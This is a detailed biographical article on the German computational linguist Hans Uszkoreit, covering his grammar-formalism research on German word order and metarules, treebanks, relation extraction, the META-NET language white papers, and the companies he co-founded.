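# Hans Uszkoreit: career and public views of a German computational linguist

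## From Berlin to Texas, Stanford and IBM: the grammar of German word order, 1973–1988

Hans Uszkoreit (born 1950) is a German computational linguist who studies human language with formal and computer models. His early research was on grammar formalisms, which are precise notations for writing the rules of a language so that a computer can run them. In 1988 he took up a chair at Saarland University and started the language technology lab of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He is still a scientific director at DFKI, according to its *Prof. Dr. Hans Uszkoreit*.

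### Education and first posts

Uszkoreit grew up in East Berlin, where his high school expelled him. According to Saarland University's *Hans Uszkoreit, Short Bio*, he spent fifteen months in prison, mainly for protesting against the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, and then escaped to West Berlin.

The dates below come from Uszkoreit's *Curriculum Vitae* (2009). From 1973 to 1977 he studied linguistics, computer science and philosophy at the Technische Universität Berlin. He worked as a freelance journalist for the last two of those years and helped found the city magazine *Zitty* in 1977. That same year he went to the University of Texas at Austin on a Fulbright grant, and he was able to enter the doctoral programme with a second Fulbright grant for 1978–79.

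In Austin he was a research associate from 1977 to 1980 on METAL, a large project at the university's Linguistics Research Center for machine translation from German into English. A program translating German cannot assume that the first noun phrase in a sentence is the subject, as a program reading English usually can, and the order of German noun phrases became his dissertation topic. His first conference paper, written with Lauri Karttunen and Rebecca Root in 1981, was about analyzing Finnish word forms by computer.

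He moved to Stanford in 1981 as a research assistant. From 1982 to 1986 he was a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI International, a research institute in nearby Menlo Park. From 1983 he also worked at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI), first as a senior researcher and later as a project leader. He finished the Texas doctorate in 1984. Karttunen chaired the committee, which included Stanley Peters, a specialist in the mathematics of grammars who was by then writing papers with Uszkoreit. CSLI published the dissertation, *Word Order and Constituent Structure in German*, as a book in 1987.

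### Six orders and one rule

German word order is mostly fixed. The verb has its place, and so do the words inside a noun phrase. The freedom lies in how the larger phrases line up, and Uszkoreit (1983), in *A Framework for Processing Partially Free Word Order*, illustrated it with this sentence:

*Dann hatte der Doktor dem Mann die Pille gegeben.*

Word for word, it reads "then had the doctor the man the pill given". *Der Doktor* is nominative and so the subject, *dem Mann* is dative (the receiver), and *die Pille* is accusative (the thing given). Because the articles show who does what, the three phrases can change places without changing the facts reported. Uszkoreit counted all six orders as possible.

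They are not interchangeable in conversation, though. Doctor–man–pill is the neutral order. Doctor–pill–man is suitable when the man is the new information. A speaker would use pill–doctor–man to answer "Who gave whom the pill?". Uszkoreit listed four principles: the neutral order is subject, indirect object, direct object; new information (the "focus") follows old; personal pronouns precede other noun phrases; and light phrases precede heavy ones. These principles can conflict. If the man is the new information, the first principle puts him before the pill and the second puts him after it.

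Ordinary phrase structure rules handle this badly. A rule such as S → NP-nom NP-dat NP-acc V, where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase and V the verb, specifies both the parts of the sentence and their order. The six possible orders of the noun phrases therefore need six rules, and clauses that begin with the verb need six more. Nothing in the twelve rules shows that they all describe the same clause.

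Generalized Phrase Structure Grammar (GPSG), a theory that the linguists Gerald Gazdar and Geoffrey Pullum were developing at the time, offered a way to separate the two kinds of information. An immediate dominance rule lists the parts, with commas to show that their order means nothing:

S → NP-nom, NP-dat, NP-acc, V

Linear precedence rules then restrict the order. "NP < V" requires every noun phrase to come before the verb wherever the two are sisters (parts of the same larger phrase). The dominance rule alone would allow all 24 arrangements of four parts, and adding this precedence rule leaves exactly the six.

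Not all six orders suit any given conversation, and the standard theory had difficulty accounting for this. It rules out any sequence that breaks even one precedence rule. Suppose a linguist adds both "dative < accusative" and "old < new" to the grammar. If the man is new information and the pill is old, putting the man before the pill breaks "old < new", and putting the pill before the man breaks "dative < accusative", so the grammar allows no order at all. Without these rules, it allows all six orders in every context.

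Uszkoreit's solution was to bundle the competing rules into one complex rule and change the condition for passing it. A phrase γ may precede a phrase δ if the pair breaks none of the clauses in the bundle, or if it breaks some but obeys at least one other. With each clause written as αᵢ < βᵢ, where α and β are sets of grammatical features, the condition is:

$$\bigvee_i(\alpha_i\subseteq\delta\,\wedge\,\beta_i\subseteq\gamma)\;\rightarrow\;\bigvee_i(\alpha_i\subseteq\gamma\,\wedge\,\beta_i\subseteq\delta)$$

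The left side is true when some clause is broken, and the right side when some clause is obeyed. His bundle for German had five clauses: nominative before dative, nominative before accusative, dative before accusative, old before new, and pronoun before non-pronoun. For the doctor's sentence, which has no pronouns, applying the condition to every pair of phrases gives these results:

| What is new | Orders that pass |
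|---|---|
| nothing, or everything | doctor–man–pill |
| the pill | doctor–man–pill |
| the man | doctor–man–pill, doctor–pill–man |
| the doctor | doctor–man–pill, man–doctor–pill, man–pill–doctor |
| doctor and man | doctor–man–pill, doctor–pill–man, pill–doctor–man |
| doctor and pill | doctor–man–pill, man–doctor–pill |
| man and pill | doctor–man–pill |

The rule always allows the neutral order, which does sound acceptable even when the man is the new information. It excludes the order doctor–pill–man when the pill is the new information, because that order breaks two of the rule's clauses and obeys none. Uszkoreit marked that sentence as bad. These judgments agree with those the linguist Jürgen Lenerz had collected in 1977 from a large number of test sentences.

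The table lacks one order, pill–man–doctor, although the paper begins by counting all six as possible. The rules exclude this order whatever is new, because the man must be new information for the pill to precede him but old information for him to precede the doctor. The gap probably arises because the bundle lacks the light-before-heavy principle, which Uszkoreit set aside because it needs information about sound. Adding a clause for that principle would allow the sixth order when the subject at the end is long enough. The paper reports no empirical shortcomings, but it works through only three labelled sentences.

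Uszkoreit's *Constraints On Order* (1986) allows the clauses to refer to phonological information as well as to case, discourse role and thematic role (who acts, who receives). A serious limitation of the approach is that all clauses count equally and an order is either permitted or not, while speakers find some permitted orders much more natural than others. Uszkoreit recognized this and noted signs that certain clauses "win out" more often, but left the choice among permitted orders to a separate stylistic component. His basic observation that none of these factors is an absolute rule has lasted better than the details of his approach. It still held when Steinberger (1994) reviewed the factors in German phrase order, with animacy and others added to the list.

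Building focus into the ordering rules also had a practical motive. It keeps a program that generates German from producing orders that do not fit the conversation. The program could instead produce all the orders and have a second module discard the bad ones, but that module would need much of the syntax again. A program that analyses sentences can likewise drop a wrong analysis early.

### Rules that generate rules

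The one dominance rule for the doctor's sentence was not itself a basic rule of the grammar. Uszkoreit started from a rule for the verb phrase, VP → NP-dat, NP-acc, V, which covers verbs like *geben* (give), and derived the sentence rule from it with a metarule:

VP → X, V ⇒ S → NP-nom, X, V

This means that if the grammar has a rule that builds a verb phrase from a verb and other material, it also has a rule that builds a sentence directly from that verb, the same material and a subject. The result is a flat clause in which subject and objects are sisters. This matters for German because a subject could not stand between two objects if the verb and objects formed a closed phrase.

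Noam Chomsky's grammar used transformations to turn one sentence structure into another, and GPSG replaced them with metarules. Uszkoreit and Peters (1986), in *On Some Formal Properties Of Metarules*, described metarules as pairs of rule templates: if the grammar has a rule of form A, it also has the corresponding rule of form B. The linguist lists some basic rules, applies the metarules to them, then applies the metarules again to the results, and so on. Uszkoreit and Peters asked how much this method, which looks like shorthand, could do.

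The answer depends on what the variable X can stand for. If it can stand for any string of symbols, it is called an essential variable in GPSG. Linguists knew that several essential variables in one metarule made the grammar more powerful, but the computer scientist Aravind Joshi had conjectured that with only one per metarule, the grammar would still describe only context-free languages, the class that ordinary phrase structure rules can describe. A program can analyse a sentence in such a language in time proportional to at most the cube of the sentence's length.

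Joshi's conjecture is false. Grammars with one essential variable per metarule generate exactly the recursively enumerable languages, which are all the languages whose sentences a computer program could list. Vargas (1988), in *Gramatica de estructura sintagmatica generalizada (GESG)*, gives this theorem and its proof from the 1985 report version of the paper. The proof uses the right-hand side of a rule as a workspace. It starts with any rewriting system that has start symbol S, then adds a new start symbol S′, a marker A′ and a single basic rule, S′ → A′ S A′. For each instruction "replace X by Y" in the original system, a metarule makes the replacement just after the first marker. Other metarules move the symbol in that position to the far end, so that each part of the string can be reached in turn. A last metarule removes the markers. Each new grammar rule is then one step of the original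 computation, and the finished rules produce its output.

Vargas's small example shows how quickly this leaves ordinary grammar behind. Start with A a b A, where A is a marker that leaves no trace in the finished sentence. Metarules take the *a* after the first marker and put two at the end, do the same with the *b*, and then reset the markers. One pass turns *ab* into *aabb*, the next gives *aaaabbbb*, and the length doubles every time. No context-free grammar can do this, because the sentences of an infinite context-free language always include some whose lengths rise in equal steps. (Vargas calls the language context-free on the ground that it is part of a larger context-free one, but that does not follow.)

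Vanishing markers are an obvious possible cause of undecidability, so Uszkoreit and Peters also considered grammars without them. This restriction rules out many languages, but some of those that remain are still undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every string whether it belongs to the language.

The theorem meant that a parser for an unrestricted metarule grammar might never finish. It also meant that GPSG could no longer explain why human languages have the grammars they do, since it excluded no language whose sentences a computer could list. Peters had already proved the same about Chomsky's transformations with Robert Ritchie in 1973, and escaping that result was a good part of GPSG's appeal. Uszkoreit co-wrote *Formal Constraints on Metarules* (Shieber, Stucky and colleagues, 1983), which conceded that the theorem may not matter to a linguist who only wants a compact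 description of one language. The four-author paper reviewed the repairs proposed so far and found none that was both safe to compute and linguistically justified.

Gazdar had suggested replacing essential variables with ones that range over a fixed list. This restores context-free power, but the list contains only the verb patterns that the linguist has thought of. If the language gains a verb with a new pattern, the metarule silently fails to cover it until someone extends the list, and working out the right list in advance is undecidable in general. The theorem still holds under a second restriction, which confined metarules to rules headed by a single word.

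The third proposal, finite closure, let each metarule apply only once in deriving any given rule. This does guarantee context-free power, but Shieber and colleagues objected that nobody had offered linguistic evidence for it and that some languages seem to need repeated application. They cited a German sentence of Uszkoreit's in which a foreman slowly, maliciously and unnoticed puts ten greasy iron disks into an apprentice's pocket. It has six adverbial phrases scattered among its other parts, so a metarule that inserts one adverb would have to apply six times. Uszkoreit's own word-order paper, from the same 1983 conference, nevertheless relied on finite closure to keep its rule set finite, evidently because he regarded it as a workable stopgap.

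In their 1985 book, Gazdar and colleagues kept metarules but placed general restrictions on them, and Carl Pollard's successor to GPSG dropped them altogether. Vargas credits the Uszkoreit–Peters results with much of that shift, which may be generous, since the theory had many other problems. Uszkoreit also became more critical of GPSG. His *Linear Precedence In Discontinuous Constituents* (1986) concludes that the framework of the time could not describe how German fronting interacts with word order, and lists his own analyses of 1982 and 1984 among those that had missed or mishandled some of the data.

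### Unification: PATR-II, categorial grammar and STUF

Over the same years he was working with a different kind of formalism at SRI. In a unification grammar, each word or phrase has a description made of features and values, and the central operation, unification, merges two descriptions into one. If they conflict, it fails. Agreement between subject and verb is the standard illustration, and Uszkoreit (1986), in *Categorial Unification Grammars*, writes it like this:

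X0 → X1 X2
X0 category = S
X1 category = NP
X2 category = VP
X1 agreement = X2 agreement

The last line requires the subject and verb to agree in person and number. In "the dog sleeps", both are third person singular, so their descriptions merge. "The dogs sleeps" fails because plural and singular conflict. "The sheep" is not marked for number, so it can merge with "sleeps", and the combined description is singular. This one rule covers every combination of person and number, whereas a grammar with plain category symbols would need a separate rule for each.

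The rule is written in the notation of PATR, which Stuart Shieber, Uszkoreit and others developed at SRI and which is best known in its second version, PATR-II. Its designers kept PATR-II as free of linguistic theory as they could, so that grammarians of different schools could write, test and compare their grammars in one notation with a well-defined meaning. PATR-II also had templates, which let a linguist state once what all transitive verbs share and merge that into each verb's entry.

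In 1986, Uszkoreit's "Categorial Unification Grammar" combined unification with the much older tradition of categorial grammar, in which nearly all the information is stored in the words. "Likes" has the category (S\N)/N, which means it combines with a noun to its right and then with a noun to its left to make a sentence. Two general rules, one for each direction, replace the list of phrase structure rules. The old notation could not express how the features of one part affect those of the whole. Uszkoreit rewrote each category as a feature description with slots for the argument, the result and the direction, so that unification could carry agreement, case and meaning between them.

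The paper acknowledges that the simplest version of the translation wrongly accepts "likes Paul likes Paul" as a sentence. The second "likes Paul" needs a noun on its left. The first has no category feature that conflicts with "noun", and unification fails only on a contradiction, so the two descriptions merge. The fix was to require that the subject have no unfilled slots of its own.

Uszkoreit returned to word order in this work too. A categorial grammar can manage completely free order or fixed order, but the German mixture of the two is harder. Uszkoreit proposed applying his linear precedence rules to the list of phrases that a verb combines with, including adverbials. He admitted that this made parsing harder, and he presented the approach as a family of formalisms to explore, not a finished theory. Kameyama (1988) took up categorial unification grammar for a grammar shared between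 several languages. In *Position Paper*, Morrill names Uszkoreit as a representative of the "unificational" school, one of three in computational work on categorial grammar.

In 1986 Uszkoreit spent six months on a research fellowship at IBM Germany in Stuttgart. He returned later that year to lead a team in LILOG, IBM's project on "Linguistic and Logical Methods for the Understanding of German Texts". He also taught at the University of Stuttgart. LILOG had to connect grammar with knowledge about the world. For example, a paper he wrote with three colleagues in 1987 deals with sorts (classes of things) and the objects that a text refers to.

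The grammar formalism from this period was STUF, the Stuttgart Type Unification Formalism. It kept PATR's merging of feature graphs but gave it a new mathematical basis. Uszkoreit's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two papers on STUF from 1988. One, written with Gosse Bouma and Esther König for IBM's research journal, presents a flexible graph-unification formalism and its use in language processing. The other, written with Christoph Beierle and Udo Pletat, characterizes STUF algebraically. The title of a 1989 essay, "From Feature Bundles to Abstract Data Types", summarizes the direction of this work. Programmers already had a theory of data types, which defines a kind of object by the operations that apply to it, and Uszkoreit was using that theory to describe words and phrases when he left IBM for Saarbrücken in 1988.

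## The Saarland chair and the DFKI language technology lab, from 1988

### University and laboratory

In 1988 Uszkoreit took up a new chair of computational linguistics at Saarland University. He started the Department of Computational Linguistics and Phonetics there, and from 2000 he was also a professor of computer science. DFKI, a non-profit partnership of public bodies and companies, also began in 1988. Uszkoreit built up its laboratory for language technology, which is software that processes human language, such as spelling checkers, translation systems and search engines.

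Sources differ on when the lab started. DFKI's profile of Uszkoreit gives 1988, while his CV and his Saarland University biography give 1989. According to the CV, he became Scientific Director only in 1997, so he had apparently run the lab for eight years before he received the title. He led the lab until 2017, and from 2007 to 2017 he also built up and ran DFKI's Berlin site.

Many of his co-authors at DFKI were his doctoral students at the university. His CV lists 21 dissertations he supervised between 1994 and 2007. These students included Wojciech Skut, Brigitte Krenn and Thorsten Brants, who worked with him on German corpora, and Feiyu Xu, who worked with him on extracting facts from text.

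At first the lab continued with hand-written grammar. Its DISCO system (1994) handled dialogues about appointments, and from 1993 Uszkoreit's group supplied grammatical analysis for Verbmobil, a German project to translate spoken negotiations. Both used Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG), the unification-based successor to GPSG. But statistical methods were becoming more common, and in 1994 he gave a lecture in Athens titled "Logics or Statistics: What is the Proper Methodology for Computational Linguistics?". Over the next decade his group tried to use both hand-written grammar and statistics.

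### A German corpus with crossing branches

A statistical parser learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have already analysed. German still lacked one when Skut, Krenn and colleagues (1997) described how to build one in *An Annotation Scheme for Free Word Order Languages*.

The existing formats suited English. They represented each phrase as an unbroken stretch of text. If part of a phrase stood elsewhere, the annotator left an empty marker, or trace, in its expected place and linked the two. German sentences need such links constantly. The eight-word sentence *Daran wird ihn Anna erkennen, daß er weint* ("Anna will recognise him by his crying") needs three.

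Skut and his co-authors let the branches of the tree cross instead. In *schade, daß kein Arzt anwesend ist, der sich auskennt* ("a pity that no competent doctor is here"), the relative clause at the end belongs to *kein Arzt* (no doctor), although two words stand between them. The tree attaches the clause to *kein Arzt* anyway. It records which words belong together, and the text preserves their order. Uszkoreit's 1983 grammar had separated the same two kinds of information with its dominance and precedence rules.

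The trees are flat, and most of the detail is in the labels on the branches, such as subject, accusative object, modifier and head. There were 16 labels for phrases and 34 for functions. The group wanted linguists of any school to be able to use the corpus, so it left disputed questions open. For example, theories disagree about whether the article or the noun is the head of a noun phrase, so the scheme gives both the same label. An extra link marks a word with two roles, such as *mich* in *er bat mich zu kommen* ("he asked me to come"), which is the object of *bat* and the understood subject of *kommen*.

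Annotation was slow, so the group had a program do part of it. The annotator marked a phrase and named its type, Q, and the program proposed a function for each part. If the parts have types T₁ to Tₖ, it chose the functions G₁ to Gₖ that maximize

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} P_Q(T_i\mid T_{i-1},T_{i-2})\cdot P_Q(G_i\mid T_i)$$

The second factor is the probability that a part of type Tᵢ has function Gᵢ within a phrase of type Q. The first factor should account for the neighbouring parts, but as printed it contains only types, which are fixed before the program starts, so it cannot affect the choice. This is probably a misprint, since standard taggers condition each label on the two labels before it.

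When the best label scored only slightly higher than the second best, the program asked the annotator to confirm it. The group trained the program on 90% of about 1,100 sentences and tested it on the other 10%, using ten different splits. The program was confident about 90% of the labels, and 97% of those were right. Of the remaining labels, 75% were right, for an overall accuracy of 95%. The average annotation time per sentence fell from about four minutes to three. Most errors confused the subject with one of the objects, as one might expect in a language where position is a poor guide to either. The test was easy because a person had already supplied the structure, so it measured labelling and not parsing.

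The group's NEGRA corpus, which used this scheme, grew to about 20,000 newspaper sentences. Its successor used the same crossing branches and had reached 40,000 sentences, or about 800,000 words, by July 2003, according to *TIGER* (2004). Annotating 40,000 sentences at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours.

A treebank also let linguists study the degrees of naturalness that Uszkoreit's ordering rules had left out. Skut and colleagues described acceptability in German as a gradual transition. With a large corpus, linguists could count how often writers chose each order and compare the counts with results from experiments on how people produce and understand sentences.

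### Deep and shallow processing

Deep processing means a full grammatical analysis of a sentence, such as a unification grammar provides. Shallow processing is a fast, partial analysis by patterns or statistics, which might find only the names, simple phrases and clause boundaries. By 2000, industry relied almost entirely on shallow methods, because deep ones were slow and often failed on ordinary text.

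What shallow methods miss is clear from an example in Crysmann, Frank and colleagues (2002), in *An Integrated Architecture for Shallow and Deep Processing*:

*Peter Miscke zufolge wurde Dietmar Hopp gebeten, die Entwicklungsabteilung zu übernehmen.*

It means "According to Peter Miscke, Dietmar Hopp was asked to take over the development division". A program that collects news of management changes can easily find the two names and the verb *übernehmen* (take over). To identify which man will take over, it must determine that Hopp is the subject of the passive verb and also the understood subject of the infinitive. A full HPSG analysis provides this, but a simple pattern is enough for a phrase like *Nachfolger von Helmut Kohl* (successor of Helmut Kohl).

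The WHITEBOARD project (2000–2002) combined shallow and deep text analysis. A shallow program processed the text first, at about 30,000 words per second, and stored its results in layers of annotation that the deep parser could read. This mainly helped with words missing from the grammar's lexicon. The system created a default entry for them from the part of speech that the shallow program had assigned. It passed on names of people, companies and places as ready-made classes, so nobody had to enter them one by one. For unknown nouns, it also looked up the meaning in GermaNet, a large lexical database, and converted it to one of the grammar's coarser classes. The first choice of class was right in 76.5% of cases, but GermaNet contained only about half of the 4,664 unknown nouns in the test.

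The group tried the system on 20,568 newspaper sentences from the NEGRA corpus, which averaged 17 words:

| | Deep grammar alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with every word covered | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Sentences analysed | 2,569 (12.5%) | 4,546 (22.1%) |

The combination nearly doubled the number of analysed sentences, but almost four in five still failed, so vocabulary was only part of the problem. Among sentences whose words were all covered, the share analysed fell from 44% to 31%, partly because of a technical fault. About 10% of the sentences that the deep grammar could analyse alone failed in the combined system, and the group suspected the interface that passed on information about word forms.

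These figures also count any analysis as a success. The deep grammar alone produced about 16 analyses for each sentence it could handle, and the evaluation did not check whether the right one was among them. The paper supports its claims about better fact extraction and grammar checking with examples but no measurements.

The follow-up project DeepThought kept shallow methods as the reliable base and added deep analysis for precision, as Uszkoreit, Callmeier and colleagues described in *Hybrid Robust Deep and Shallow Semantic Processing* (2004). One of its three planned applications was a tool to help people write documents and brainstorm together.

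### Learning to extract facts from one example

Relation extraction means finding stated facts in text, such as who won which prize in which year. Writing the extraction rules by hand takes a lot of work, and each new subject needs new ones. Xu, Uszkoreit and Li built a system called DARE that learns the rules from a few known facts, or seeds (*A Seed-driven Bottom-up Machine Learning Framework for Extracting Relations of Various Complexity*, 2007). For Nobel Prizes, each fact gave the recipient, prize, area and year, as in the seed "Ahmed Zewail, Nobel, chemistry, 1999".

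Before learning starts, other programs mark the names in the text and turn each sentence into a dependency tree, which shows which word depends on which. DARE then works in a loop:

1. It searches the documents for the parts of the seed, including variant spellings, and keeps sentences that contain at least two of them.
2. In the tree of each sentence, it replaces these parts with their roles, so that "Ahmed Zewail" becomes "recipient".
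3. It cuts out the smallest pieces of tree that contain one role, then those that contain two, and so on. These pieces become rules, and larger rules can use smaller ones.
4. It scores the rules and applies them to the documents, starting with the most complex.
5. It scores the facts it finds and uses the good ones as seeds for the next round. The loop ends when no new facts turn up.

The third step is the main novelty. In the sentence "Mohamed ElBaradei won the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize", one rule covers the phrase "the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize" and extracts the year, prize and area. A second rule covers the verb "win" and identifies its subject as the recipient and its object as whatever the first rule matches. The first rule can be reused in other sentences, with other verbs or no verb. Many earlier systems used only patterns built around a verb, and those patterns did not specify which role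 each name filled.

A rule scores well if its words are typical of the subject and if it came from a reliable seed. Its own frequency does not count, so a rare but useful rule can survive. A new fact S gets its score from all the rules Pᵢ that found it:

$$\mathrm{score}(S)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{score}(P_i)\bigr)$$

Agreement between rules raises confidence in a fact. If two rules that each have a score of 0.5 find the same fact, the fact's score is 0.75.

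Xu and her co-authors tested how well DARE extracted facts about Nobel Prizes and management changes. In the results below, precision is the share of extracted facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the available facts that the system found.

| Texts | Seeds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prizes, 2,296 reports from 1999–2005 | 1 | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Nobel Prizes, 1,032 reports from 1981–1998 (two runs) | 1 | 87.3%, 83.8% | 31%, 32% |
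| Management changes, 199 reports (two runs) | 1 | 12.6%, 15.1% | 7.0%, 21.8% |
| Management changes, same reports | 20 | 48.4% | 34.2% |
| Management changes, same reports | 55 | 62.0% | 48.0% |

In the first test, recall was 70.9% for prizes awarded in the years that the reports covered. One example was enough for a good start on Nobel Prizes but almost useless for management changes. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to repetition in the news. Many outlets report a Nobel Prize, each in different words, so one known prize yields many rules, and those rules lead to other prizes. The management reports came from a single newspaper, which published about one report per event, so the loop soon ran out of new material. A management change also involves two people, one arriving and one leaving, who are easy to confuse.

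The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. For the Nobel Prizes, the system succeeded if it found one mention of an award, even with some parts missing, while the management test used a complete list of 256 events. The 48% recall also appears to include the 55 seeds, because 55 plus the 67 further events DARE found is about 48% of 256. DARE found a third of the events it had not been given.

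The group concluded that it should learn rules from highly repetitive text, ideally the web, and then apply them to collections where each fact appears only once. It published a web-scale version of this method in 2012.

Neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and more recently large language models, have since replaced hand-written grammars and learned extraction rules in most practical language software. Papers in the ACL Anthology's list *Hans Uszkoreit* show that his group was using neural networks by 2016 and word embeddings (numerical representations of word meaning) by 2017. The papers also show a new use for grammatical knowledge, in testing translation systems. In 2018 he and his colleagues tested 16 German–English systems on 5,000 sentences chosen to cover 106 linguistic phenomena. The systems in the next year's comparison still got about a quarter of the test items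 wrong, and idioms were among their weak points.

### META-NET and the rating of Europe's languages

Uszkoreit also coordinated META-NET, a European research network for language technology. According to ECSPM (2021), a platform of organisations that promote multilingualism, the network began in 2010 and grew to 60 research centres in 34 countries. The European Commission helped fund it through four projects.

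Its best-known product was a series of white papers on 30 European languages, which more than 200 experts prepared from mid-2010 and META-NET published in 2012. Uszkoreit edited them with Georg Rehm, a colleague at DFKI. Each paper described the state of one language and the software available for it. Pedersen (2012), in *The META-NET Language White Paper Series*, presented them as a means of reaching decision makers and journalists. (Counts of the volumes vary because Norwegian had one for each of its two written forms and a paper on Welsh followed in 2014, making 32 volumes on 31 languages.)

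The experts rated each language in four areas: machine translation, speech, text analysis, and basic resources such as text collections and dictionaries. The possible ratings were excellent, good, moderate, fragmentary, and weak or no support. For translation, they considered the quality of existing systems, the number of language pairs, the range of subjects, the available parallel texts, and the variety of products.

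*Study by Europe's Leading Language Technology Experts* (Rehm and Uszkoreit, 2012) reported that no language received a rating of "excellent" and only English received "good". Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish were among those with moderate support. Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese were in the lowest class in all four areas, and 21 of the 30 languages were in that class in at least one area. Uszkoreit called the results "most alarming" and said that many of the languages were "not yet future-proof".

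META-NET's press release was headlined "At least 21 European Languages in Danger of Digital Extinction", and more than 600 media mentions followed. The headline goes well beyond the ratings, because a language counted towards the 21 if it was weak in even one area, and a shortage of software alone does not show that people will stop using a language, online or elsewhere. The wording became stronger still as it spread. *Most European languages in danger of digital extinction*, from NaCTeM, a British text-mining centre that belonged to the network, described the four lowest-rated languages as "at the highest risk of disappearing".

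The ratings were expert judgments. Rehm, Uszkoreit and colleagues list the criteria in *An Update and Extension of the META-NET Study* but give no weights or thresholds, so another panel could not easily repeat the exercise. The lowest class also combined languages that had poor products with languages that had none. Many of the raters worked in the field for which META-NET was seeking public money, which gave them a reason to stress the gaps. The broad ranking is still plausible, because English had far more data and commercial investment than Maltese, and companies had little reason to build products for a few hundred thousand speakers.

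The update, published in 2014, extended the comparison to 47 languages and reported even larger differences. It called the new ratings a "solid first draft" and recommended finer analyses. It also concluded that the technological gap "keeps widening", but most of the added languages were small, and adding them increases the differences even if nothing has changed over time. The update left out languages with fewer than 100,000 speakers, where support was probably weakest.

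### Honours and offices

Uszkoreit chaired the programme of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in 1995. In 2000 he became a lifetime member of the International Committee on Computational Linguistics and chaired the organising committee of that year's COLING, one of the field's main conferences, held in Saarbrücken, Nancy and Luxembourg. The European Academy of Sciences elected him in 2002, and he was president of the European Association for Logic, Language and Information in 2002–2003. He was also an honorary professor at the Technische Universität Berlin, a post DFKI now lists as a former one.

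Google gave him a research award in 2012 for his group's results in relation extraction. In 2013, it gave a second award jointly to him, Feiyu Xu and Roberto Navigli to support a project in its language understanding programme.

DFKI's *Transformations of, with, and through AI* announced a symposium in Berlin on 19 September 2025 for Uszkoreit's 75th birthday. The programme in DFKI's *Transformation of, with, and through AI* (2025) listed Wolfgang Wahlster, a founding director of DFKI, speaking on "36 Years of Cooperation", which also suggests that the lab's first year was 1989. Another speaker was Uszkoreit's son Jakob, a co-author of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the neural network design behind today's large language models. The title of the talk by the Prague linguist Jan Hajič, who coordinates the European language model project OpenEuroLLM, included the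 question "Is There Still a Place for Computational Linguistics?".

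## Companies and industry posts in Germany and China

Uszkoreit co-founded at least five companies in Germany and one in Beijing. The earlier German ones sold software for particular tasks, such as answering customers' e-mail or checking technical manuals, and drew largely on research at DFKI. The latest German one, nyonic, set out in 2023 to train its own large language models.

### XtraMind and customer e-mail

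XtraMind was a DFKI spin-off in Saarbrücken. Uszkoreit's CV lists him as a co-founder and a member of its board of directors from 2000 to 2007. The company's main product, XM-MailMinder, was for businesses that received more customer e-mail than their staff could easily answer. In 2001 he wrote about the same problem in "Die Email-Flut bannen" ("Stemming the flood of e-mail"), an article on cutting costs in call centres.

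MailMinder analysed the content of each message and suggested a reply for an employee to send. In automatic mode, it sent the reply itself. It could also use the message as a query to search a company's databases for related information. A 2003 advertisement in DFKI's newsletter announced a second version that assigned messages to employees according to their expertise. Customers could set their own rules for this in a graphical editor. The contact person was Klaus Netter, who had worked with Uszkoreit on the DISCO dialogue system.

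The broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 used MailMinder for its viewer service, which received up to 2,000 e-mails a day. DFKI's newsletter also reported that during the 2003 Tour de France, a viewer service of the public broadcaster ARD handled a 300% rise in e-mail without adding editors. These accounts are promotional and include no information on how often the suggested replies were right.

MailMinder has since changed owners and names several times. By 2010 it belonged to Living-e, a company in Karlsruhe. Uszkoreit left XtraMind's board in 2007 and joined Living-e's scientific advisory board, so Living-e probably took over XtraMind that year. Living-e and another German company, Empolis, joined the American firm Attensity in 2009. A year later they merged to become Attensity Europe, and MailMinder became Attensity Respond, according to Sematell's *Living-e AG and Empolis GmbH merge to form Attensity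 Europe GmbH*.

Attensity Europe separated from its American parent in January 2016. The next month it took the name Sematell and renamed the program ReplyOne. Sematell (2016) still said its message-sorting algorithm came from joint work with DFKI, though it had refined the algorithm many times. The private equity firm PINOVA Capital bought a majority stake in the company in January 2022, according to MergerLinks' *PINOVA Capital completed the acquisition of a majority stake in Sematell* (2022). POELLATH, the law firm that advised PINOVA, reported that Sematell had about 70 employees and more than 120 installations. Sematell exhibited at a customer service trade fair in February 2026, according to CCW's *Sematell*.

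### Acrolinx and the checking of company texts

Acrolinx sold software that checks texts against the writing rules that large companies often set for their staff. These rules may require a manual to use one term for each part, keep sentences short and avoid certain constructions, so that customers understand it and translators can work quickly.

The research behind it came from a DFKI project to build a grammar and style checker. According to DFKI's *FLAG*, the project combined shallow and deep processing. A simple pattern can find a forbidden word, but a program needs more of the sentence's structure to detect that a verb does not agree with a distant subject. The researchers studied collections of text to decide which errors to look for and left the final decision about each correction to the user.

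The software company SAP became an early user. *Controlled Authoring at SAP* (Lieske, Thielen et al., 2002) describes how the company assessed several existing products and then hired DFKI to help automate the checking of its documents. SAP's staff wrote the style rules, while DFKI wrote more general grammar rules. According to DFKI, writers could run the checks inside Microsoft Word, at first only for German and English.

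Andrew Bredenkamp, who co-wrote the SAP paper, founded Acrolinx with Sabine Lehmann and Uszkoreit in February 2002. Uszkoreit served on its advisory board. Ulrich Callmeier, who worked with him on the DeepThought project, became chief technology officer in 2003. The company released its first product, Acrocheck, in March 2004. According to Acrolinx's timeline, Symantec became its first American customer that October, and revenue passed $1 million in December 2006. Huawei, Cisco and Adobe became customers in the next two years.

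The technology later changed, but twenty years after FLAG the company was still mixing methods to suit the task. In a conference presentation, Acrolinx (2022) described correcting grammar with a transformer, the neural network design from the 2017 paper that Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote. Another tool compared numerical representations of sentences to find wording close to messages that a customer had already approved. For gender-neutral and respectful language, the company combined a transformer with word lists and hand-written rules.

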